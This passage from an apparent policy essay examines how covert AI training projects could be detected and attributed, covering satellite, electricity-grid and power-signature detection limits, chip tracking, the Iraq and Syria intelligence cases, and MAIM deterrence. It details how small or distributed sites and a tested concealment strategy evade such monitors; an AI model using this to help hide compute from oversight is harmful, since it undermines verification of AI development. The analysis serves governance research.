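Not every estimate is this accurate. The specifications suggest that a unit's true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. When Epoch could check its estimates against another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, Epoch had tuned the model on the same data, so it will probably do somewhat worse on new sites. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes larger errors. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft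 site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips.

Power is also an imperfect guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry puts the IT power of each of the site's three buildings at 79 MW, so the installed cooling can far exceed what the computers use. Epoch estimates that the first building holds 40,000 H100-equivalents and that the third, which opened around June 2026, holds about 111,000 on the same power, because it assumes that Google filled the third with newer chips.

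### How small a site can be and still show

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews how well each detection method would work as sites get smaller. It concludes that investigators could find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 MW, if nobody is hiding them. Below that size, detection gets much harder.

Cooling is again the reason. A 10 MW site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so this equipment looks out of place on a building that small. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket. A 100 kW site fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside.

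The 10 MW threshold is based on one small test of an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in pictures. The classifier found every facility above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about smaller sites, since a classifier that detects half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the test doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

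Deliberate concealment raises the limit on how large a site can be without being detected. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They describe this range as very uncertain because few people have studied how well concealment works.

Epoch's database shows some of what open sources can find. In November 2025 it covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By 3 December 2026 the estimate was 46%, although the true share could be from 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page includes a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch estimates has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened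 in 2024 or later, so the rest of the world's AI computing power is not necessarily hidden. But Epoch finds many of its sites through announcements and news reports, so its coverage doesn't show how many covert sites it would find.

### How patience shrinks a training run

A developer can do the same training with fewer chips by taking longer. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates how many H100 chips a run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations would need over 740 days. An H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Parshall assumes that training achieves 40% of this:

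10²⁷ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800 chips

With cooling, each chip accounts for about 1.6 kW. The table applies the same calculation to smaller runs and to a faster schedule.

| Operations in the run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Chips needed for 740 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 162,000 | 260 MW | 19,800 | 32 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 16,200 | 26 MW | 1,980 | 3.2 MW |
| 10²⁵ | 1,620 | 2.6 MW | 198 | 0.3 MW |
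| 10²⁴ | 162 | 0.3 MW | 20 | 0.03 MW |

A developer can keep a run of 10²⁶ operations below the 10 MW threshold by spreading it over two years, but a developer in a hurry would exceed the threshold. During a slow run, a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. Parshall estimates that at today's rate of progress, no run longer than about 4.5 months is worth starting. The two-year figure assumes that an international agreement has slowed progress.

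Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Satellites could help enforce the highest limit, even against a patient developer, but would be almost useless for enforcing the lowest. They might also miss training runs for some models that were recently near the frontier. DeepSeek's V3, for example, trained on 2,048 chips, which would draw about 3.3 MW by Parshall's figures. That is roughly the size of the largest site Clymer's classifier missed.

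### Looking for small sites in electricity data

A developer could also divide a run among many small sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others only occasionally. Parshall asked whether data from the US electricity grid could reveal such sites.

The smallest site in the study has 16 H100 chips, roughly the most that a draft treaty from MIRI, an American AI safety institute, would leave unregistered. A chip and its share of the server draw about 1 kW in use, and cooling adds some 60%:

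16 × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

This is about as much as 20 American households use on average, so the site would stand out on a home's meter. It would also stand out on its own commercial meter, because it would run day and night. A typical business has a load factor (average consumption divided by peak consumption) of about 0.5, while the site's would be close to 1. About 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged over 50 kW, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9. If that rate held for all 943,000, utilities would flag about 7,000 innocent buildings, few enough to inspect. But the sample was not representative, and a model of the national building stock suggests a much lower rate.

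Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia stole about 850 GWh of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites, which Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kW each. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. A covert developer who paid for its power, as the growers did not, would leave no gap between the two figures.

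Grid data cannot single out a small site whose consumption blends into that of a much larger customer, so inspectors would have to visit possible locations at random. Parshall estimates that the US has about 235,000 places that could mask a 16-chip site. A two-year run of 10²⁶ operations would use about 131 of them. By the 3/n rule, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

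3 × 235,000 ÷ 131 ≈ 5,400

That is about 2,700 inspections a year, close to Parshall's own figure of 2,649. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 a year. A smaller run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 sites, so finding one of them would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

Both inspection figures assume that inspectors recognise a site whenever they visit it, and that every site too large to blend in shows up in electricity data. Parshall also tried a crude screen that flagged any meter whose monthly consumption rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. It missed 17% to 26% of the sites too large to blend in, and flagged 17 of 804 meters when there were no sites to find. With this screen and inspectors who recognise a site only half the time, the number of inspections rises about fourfold, to nearly 100,000 a year for the smaller run.

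Faster power measurements could help detect training, which draws power in pulses. To test whether a detector could find these pulses, Parshall added power logs from real training jobs to recordings from two research campuses' electricity networks. Depending on how the site was wired, the detector either found the pulses in almost every hour or mostly could not distinguish them from the background. The jump in consumption when a site switched on was often easier to find. At a single building's meter, a second detector caught 98% to 100% of these jumps however the site was wired, with at most 2.5 false alarms a week. On a line carrying nearly five times as much power, it did just as well if the site drew from only one of the line's three wires. If the site drew evenly from all three, the detector caught at most 24% of the jumps, even with a more sensitive setting that produced more false alarms.

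False alarms would be a serious problem in a nationwide search. Parshall set the pulse detector to give about one false alarm a day, but in a few tests, when the background changed from week to week, it gave 7 to 13 times as many. The US has roughly 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations towards customers, so even one false alarm a day on each would mean about 200,000 a day. The pulse is therefore better suited to checking a suspected site than to searching a country. Parshall has not yet tested the method on a live site.

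The method also requires honest data from utilities, so a government could use it to look for private developers at home but not to find another government's project abroad.

### Finding the owner

Permits and tax agreements often identify the owner of a large site, and the design of the buildings can also help. When Epoch's researchers were looking for Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they recognised the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Malware analysts use similar reasoning when they link two programs by their shared code.

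Investigators could also use chip sales. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch's data, report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. These figures appear to count H100-equivalents, not physical chips, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents are about 25% of the world total. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers that Epoch doesn't list separately. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and would be enough for more than 300 sites with 10,000 each. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a hundred times the size at which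 detection by satellite starts to become difficult.

"Traced" also overstates what Epoch did, because it did not follow individual chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft about 21% of the total. This can produce a good estimate of how many chips Microsoft owns, but it does not show where any of them are.

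Epoch's figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Epoch cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024. A site with a tenth of that number would be near the limit of what satellites can detect.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Investigators could therefore account for most of it by auditing five companies. The estimate doesn't include chips sold in 2026.

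### An owner is not a user

Even when a site is well documented, its user may be uncertain. Epoch lists Google as the owner of the chips in Omaha but gives the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". The site has about 199,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 20 times the size that Koopmanschap and Barten consider mostly detectable. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page, Google also uses its chips for search and advertising and rents some to other companies. One of those customers is Anthropic, which competes with Google DeepMind.

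Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
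| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Together these come to 6.1 million, about 30% of the world total of 20.2 million. Most AI chips were therefore probably not used for frontier development, and owning many chips is weak evidence of a frontier project.

The range is narrowest for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which has owned most of the chips it uses. It is much wider for Google DeepMind, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its own divisions and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI relies on power figures the company published, and a covert developer would not publish such figures.

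A cloud provider knows who pays to use its chips, just as a hosting company knows who rents a server. An investigator who can demand the provider's records may soon have a customer's name, though it could be the name of a front company. Without those records, the investigator may know only who owns the building that houses the chips, much as the investigators Lin describes at first knew only whose computer the attack had come from.

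Staff can sometimes provide the missing evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten list interviews, whistleblower protections and tracking where AI researchers work among the proposed ways to find hidden capacity. These methods should work best against large projects, because small sites employ fewer people who might talk. Parshall estimates that a network of 130 small sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians, plus electricians and others who might notice an unusual installation.

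### What the computers are doing

A power meter can help show whether chips are training a model or running a finished one for users. In large-scale training, thousands of chips usually calculate together and then slow down together to exchange results, so a facility's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Users' requests arrive irregularly, and answering them produces no such rhythm.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that uses a technique from sonar to follow this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It was tested on simulated data for a facility where the inspector owns the meter. If the operator wasn't hiding anything and the meter took at least two readings a second, the detector recognised at least 96% of five-minute periods of training, with false alarms in 1% of periods without a large training run. A simpler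 test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of training periods when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results over time into a single decision. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms in total.

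The most effective concealment strategy the researchers tested hid 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. In experiments with a very small model, the strategy also required 93% more computing to reach the same result. It is unknown whether large models would need a similar increase. The researchers also describe an untested countermeasure that could remove the signal without slowing the training, though they think a second meter could expose it.

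The simulation assumes that a training run pulses about once a second, and the detector searches for rhythms between 0.3 and 1.7 pulses a second. The real jobs in Parshall's tests pulsed once every 10 to 16 seconds, well below that range. Those jobs ran on at most 16 chips, so a frontier run may behave differently. Inspectors could also search for slower rhythms. But the detection rates remain predictions until someone measures large runs at a facility's meter.

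Even a perfect detector would only establish that something at the site has a regular rhythm. Some hardware produces one by itself, and a finished model can produce one when it processes requests in large batches. If the site is training a model, the detector cannot show what the model is learning. A run that teaches it to design toxins could look the same as one that teaches it to forecast the weather. To tell them apart, investigators would need the training data, the model itself or someone who worked on it.

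### As dangerous models need less computing

The detection limits matter more if training a dangerous model takes 1,000 chips than if it takes 100,000, and the number required is likely to fall. Parshall assumes that training methods currently improve threefold each year. If that continued, a model that now takes 100,000 H100-equivalents to train would take 10,000 about two years from now and 1,000 about four years from now.

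Chips are also becoming more power-efficient. Epoch projects that a fifth building at Omaha, due in 2028, will add about 400,000 H100-equivalents on 79 MW. At that ratio, a site below 10 MW could hold about 50,000. Nvidia's gains have been smaller so far. By Parshall's figures, a B200 server needs about 30% less power than H100s for the same work.

Tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for buildings, because it works however small the site where the chips end up. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and three make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record every new chip at these few places. This would miss chips that people already own, and the analysis leaves out graphics cards in gaming computers, which may also become powerful enough to matter.

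### Four activities compared

| Activity | Traces it leaves | Cost of hiding it | What often remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Victims' logs, malware, servers used in the attack | Low, though a single mistake can expose the intruder | Who gave the order |
| Frontier run on 100,000 H100-equivalents or more | Buildings, cooling, power use, chip purchases, staff | Very high | Who is using the chips, and for what |
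| Fine-tune on 16 chips or fewer | A cloud provider's records, or almost nothing on private hardware | Close to zero | Whether it happened at all |
| Anonymous release | The model, the upload account, the platform's logs | Low for the uploader, higher for the model's ancestry | Who modified the model and who released it |

The largest training runs should be easier to trace than intrusions, at least to a site and its owner. The advantage is smaller when investigators need to identify who is using the chips. An intruder's choice of victims and files to steal may suggest a motive, whereas a data centre looks much the same whatever its purpose.

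A small fine-tune is harder to trace than an intrusion, because it has no victim and may never involve anyone else's computer. One job in Parshall's tests fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 16 chips. Satellites would not detect such a job, and it could end before the utility's next monthly meter reading. Investigators would probably learn of it only if someone talked, or if the developer released or used the model. If the model were released, investigators could use its fingerprint to identify the base model, but not the person who fine-tuned it.

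## Attributing a project still under way

Investigators of an intrusion work backwards from a victim, a rough date and some damage. A covert AI project may offer none of these. Investigators then have only signs that someone could build a dangerous model, and perhaps that someone wants to. Neither the ability nor the intention is necessarily an offence.

After a cyberattack wipes a hospital's computers, nobody disputes the harm, so the argument is about who did it. When an AI project is still under way, everyone may know who owns the building, and the argument is then about whether the work inside is dangerous and who controls it.

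### Judging something that has not happened

Anyone who calls an unfinished project dangerous is making a forecast. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect rival states to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

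Experts also disagree about what a finished system could do. Some fear that a sufficiently advanced AI could locate an enemy's nuclear submarines, making a first strike possible. James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that decoys, randomisation and other countermeasures would defeat such an attempt. Two governments could therefore study the same satellite images and agree on who owns a project, but disagree about how much of a threat it poses.

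Analysts who judge an ongoing AI project to be dangerous may never learn whether they were right. An accusation about a cyber intrusion can gain support years later from an indictment or a defector. But if a government stops an AI project early, nobody finds out what it would have produced, and a project that ends harmlessly may still have been a serious risk.

Publishing the evidence also does more harm to the investigation while the work continues. An exposed hacking group has to replace its tools, but the theft it committed remains on record. The owner of an exposed AI project can move the chips, divide the work among smaller sites or invent a civilian purpose before anyone has established what the project was doing.

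The worst outcome is a war started over a mistaken belief about a rival's project. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, argues that an AI race is most likely to lead to conflict through preventive attack, and writes that a state might attack to halt a rival's "real or imagined progress". Leaders' beliefs about the project matter more here than how advanced it is.

### One covert project among 1,000 sites

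Suppose that an intelligence agency has a list of 1,000 data centres and knows that exactly one houses a covert project. It has a test that flags the covert project 95% of the time and an innocent site 2% of the time. On average, the test produces 0.95 correct flags and 999 × 0.02 ≈ 20 false ones. The probability that a flagged site is the covert project is:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 19.98) ≈ 4.5%

A flag raises the probability of a covert project from 0.1% to 4.5%, but an official who hears only that the test catches 95% of covert projects could easily mistake the flag for near-proof.

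Now suppose that the agency applies a second test of the same quality to the flagged sites, and that the two tests make their errors independently. The probability for a site that fails both is:

0.95² ÷ (0.95² + 999 × 0.02²) ≈ 69%

The tradeoff is that the agency now misses the covert project about 10% of the time, up from 5%.

The 69% depends heavily on the two tests being independent. A secret military data centre that breaks codes might fail both a test based on power use and one based on unexplained chip purchases, even though it trains no dangerous model. If an innocent site that fails the first test has a 10% chance of failing the second, instead of 2%, the probability falls from 69% to 31%. With a 50% chance, it falls to 8%. If both tests rely on the same evidence and always agree, the probability stays at 4.5%.

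The calculation also assumes that a covert project exists. If the agency thinks there is only a 10% chance that one of the 1,000 sites houses a covert project, a site that fails both independent tests has about an 18% chance of housing it.

Whether a 4.5% probability is enough to act on depends on the action. If the agency attacked every site that the first test flagged, it would hit about 20 innocent ones. Such a strike would seem worthwhile only to an official who thought that leaving the project alone was 21 times worse than attacking an innocent site. Someone who thinks a rival's AI threatens the nation's survival might well think so, which makes weak tests especially dangerous here. But 4.5% is a good reason to inspect a site. About 21 visits would give the agency a 95% chance of finding the project, assuming that inspectors recognised it.

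### Iraq's aluminium tubes

For decades, intelligence agencies have had to judge unfinished nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that monitoring concentrates on the production of enriched uranium or plutonium, which needs large plants or releases detectable emissions. Assembling a weapon is much harder to observe because it can happen in a small laboratory. Similarly, a large AI training site is easier to detect than the purpose of the model.

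In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its capability since 1991. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, the presidential inquiry into the failure, attributes the mistake chiefly to a misreading of some aluminium tubes.

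In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were better suited to rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to international inspectors in 1996.

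Most of the agencies accepted that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. It was weak evidence, because the tubes could also be used in rockets. A second opinion from the army's experts on conventional weapons then made the CIA more confident, but those experts were wrong to judge the tubes a poor choice for rockets.

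When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a probable cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had built "a theory that almost could not be disproved". Analysts could not learn anything from Iraq's answer if they would have treated both a confession and a denial as signs of guilt.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that they had badly underestimated how advanced Iraq's nuclear programme was. That mistake made them suspicious, and in 2002 they feared repeating it. The Commission blames them for letting a reasonable suspicion become a presumption and for not telling leaders how thin the evidence was. This criticism doesn't rely only on hindsight, because a Senate committee found that the information available at the time indicated rockets, according to Arms Control Today's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*.

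Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, were right about Iraq's nuclear programme. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002. In January the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that if Iraq cooperated, inspectors could give credible assurance within a few months that it had no nuclear weapons programme, as UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reported. By early March they had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived the programme, according to the United Nations. They left on 17 March, after 110 days, and the invasion began that week.

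### Syria's hidden reactor

The Syrian case went much better. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), intelligence officials described years of vague signs. Information acquired from 2001 onward indicated that North Korean nuclear specialists were working with senior Syrians. By 2005 officials had indications of a joint project in eastern Syria, and analysts then found a large, unidentified building near the Euphrates in satellite images.

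Nothing visible from above showed that the building was a reactor. The builders had disguised its shape with thin outer walls and a false roof, and had piped cooling water from the river to an underground tank. Satellite searches for data centres look for obvious cooling equipment, and a similar search would have found none on this building.

In spring 2007 the agencies acquired dozens of photographs taken inside and outside the building during its construction. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the satellite images to confirm that the photographs showed the same building. They compared the reactor's tubes with those of North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. They also considered other explanations, such as electricity generation and research, but the site had no power lines and was less suited to research than facilities Syria already had.

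Israel destroyed the building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. The officials gave separate confidence levels for four judgements, and each has a rough equivalent in AI.

| Judgement about Syria | Confidence at the time of the strike | Equivalent for an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | The building is a large AI data centre |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear work | High | A company and a foreign government are cooperating on AI |
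| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium | The foreign government is involved at this site |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | The model is meant for attack |

The officials believed the last judgement because they saw no other sensible use for the reactor. They still rated their confidence in it as low because they had found no plant for separating plutonium and no work on a weapon.

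The United States said nothing publicly for more than seven months. Officials explained that confirming the strike might have pressured Syria to retaliate. Meanwhile, Syria demolished what was left of the building and buried the debris.

Independent confirmation took 19 years. After Bashar al-Assad lost power in late 2024, Syria's new authorities let the IAEA investigate, and in September 2026 the agency confirmed that the site had been a reactor under construction (Al-Monitor, 2026). Excavation had uncovered cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The wider investigation had also found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mostly reactor fuel (Murphy, 2026, for Reuters). The fuel filled a gap in the American case, because officials had nothing to share when a reporter asked in 2008 where it would come from. But it doesn't show what Syria would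 have done with the plutonium.

Inspectors can take samples, examine equipment and question staff, none of which a satellite can do. They can also clear an innocent site, which national intelligence agencies rarely have an incentive to do in public. But they need access. They got it in Iraq and reached the right answer in months, whereas the UK's statement to the IAEA board (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*) describes questions about Syria that had been outstanding for 15 years. Inspectors also often need national intelligence to tell them where to look. Allison and Herzog note that the inspection system largely missed Iraq's real programme before 1991.

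### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on judgements of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argue that a state would fear a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival kept control of the AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If all the AI powers expect this, none should risk a bid for dominance.

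Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would start with spying, then covertly degrade the rival's training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants with cyberweapons, then with missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They believe that MAIM already describes the situation between AI powers, because large data centres are hard to protect.

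Under MAIM, a state acts pre-emptively against a rival's project whenever it believes the project poses an unacceptable risk, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM therefore relies on states recognising dangerous projects in time and leaving harmless ones alone.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often won't judge a rival's progress towards superintelligence correctly. Chips and data centres are easiest to watch, but a better algorithm can matter as much, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for a rival to notice, or emerge from work spread over many laboratories. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. More aggressive spying could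 reduce such errors, but the spies might also steal the technology, and the other side can't easily tell whether they came to monitor the work or steal it.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney focus on red lines, the acts that would trigger a response. They argue that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. They also doubt that threats of sabotage are credible, because sabotage might not work and a state that attacked a nuclear power's data centres would risk devastating retaliation.

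MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and it may need the inspections to do that. MIRI adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that later improvements can make a finished model more capable. A foreign agency would have to make the same predictions with less information.

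Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They name a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AI systems does AI research fully autonomously. According to most projections, they write, rivals would have months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a vague red line can still work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid.

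Their first point is fair, but it mostly shows that the problem is real. The power-grid comparison is weaker. A blackout harms people on a known date, so the United States would know at once that someone might have crossed its line. A laboratory that hands over a little more of its research to AI each month causes no such event. Timing matters just as much, because governments that need weeks to reach a private judgement could respond to a recursion that lasts a year, but perhaps not to one that lasts a month.

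### Attributing the sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI-enabled attacks would be hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who doesn't know who might carry it out.

That answer applies to attributing the sabotage, but MAIM also depends on attributing the project correctly, because a saboteur has to know which site to disrupt and whose it is. A state that mistook a private company's project for a government's might threaten the wrong people and escalate a dispute that a regulator in the company's own country could have settled.

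Even for sabotage, the answer is only partly right. States can fear sabotage in general without knowing who would carry it out, but the escalation ladder works only if they can identify the culprit. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if other communication fails, early acts of sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. A developer may blame a failed run on a software bug and not learn that it has crossed a rival's red line. If it discovers sabotage but not the saboteur, it may retaliate against the wrong country. A third state that wanted to set two rivals against each other could encourage this mistake with a false flag.

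Anonymity also helps saboteurs. Mueller notes that threats of retaliation may not deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden, though attacks subtle enough to conceal may do less damage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The United States could carry out such a threat only if it had identified the culprit.

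A missile strike would be much easier to attribute than covert sabotage or a cyberattack, but that does not make it safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learn to resist sabotage and cyberattacks, MAIM will rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

### Thresholds, inspections and private questions

Governments could make these judgements easier by agreeing on a threshold that an outsider can check. MIRI suggests setting it early, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power, instead of waiting for a model with dangerous abilities. MIRI accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Such a threshold would also do little about dangerous models that need few chips.

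If owners had to declare their large sites, agencies would have fewer to search. Suppose that the owners of 900 of the 1,000 sites declare them and inspectors confirm that none houses the covert project. The same test, applied to the remaining 100 sites, gives a flagged site a probability of:

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 99 × 0.02) ≈ 32%

A second independent test would raise this to about 96%, compared with 69% without declarations. Inspectors can make the search far more accurate without finding the covert project themselves, but they have to inspect the declared sites well, because the project could be hidden in one of them.

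Governments will resist inspections that expose their secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argue that civilian and military AI are so similar that inspectors would need intrusive access to tell them apart, which might reveal algorithms and military weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose having an AI system examine the code on site and report only whether the project complied, though they call the idea speculative. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether hardware could help assure states that a rival's AI development won't undermine their nuclear deterrents. That is much harder to verify than the number of chips a rival has, because it depends on the effects of future technology.

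Before a visit, the accusing government should write down which findings would lower its suspicion and by how much. Otherwise, it can dismiss a clean inspection as proof of good concealment, as American analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation of the tubes. Another team with access to the same evidence should argue for the innocent explanation.

Rivals also need a private channel for asking about a suspicious site before anyone publicly accuses its owner. The owner might have a simple explanation, such as a contract for a national cloud service, that outsiders could check against shipping and customer records. A government that is hiding something can back down more easily if its own public doesn't know about the inquiry. American officials had a similar concern when they kept quiet about the strike on Syria.

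If a project's owner is guilty, asking them privately gives them warning, and they may start moving equipment. Whoever asks should therefore save satellite images and suppliers' records beforehand, keep watching the site, and request a visit by a fixed date. A refusal would justify closer monitoring or a halt to chip sales, which the seller can resume if the suspicion proves wrong.
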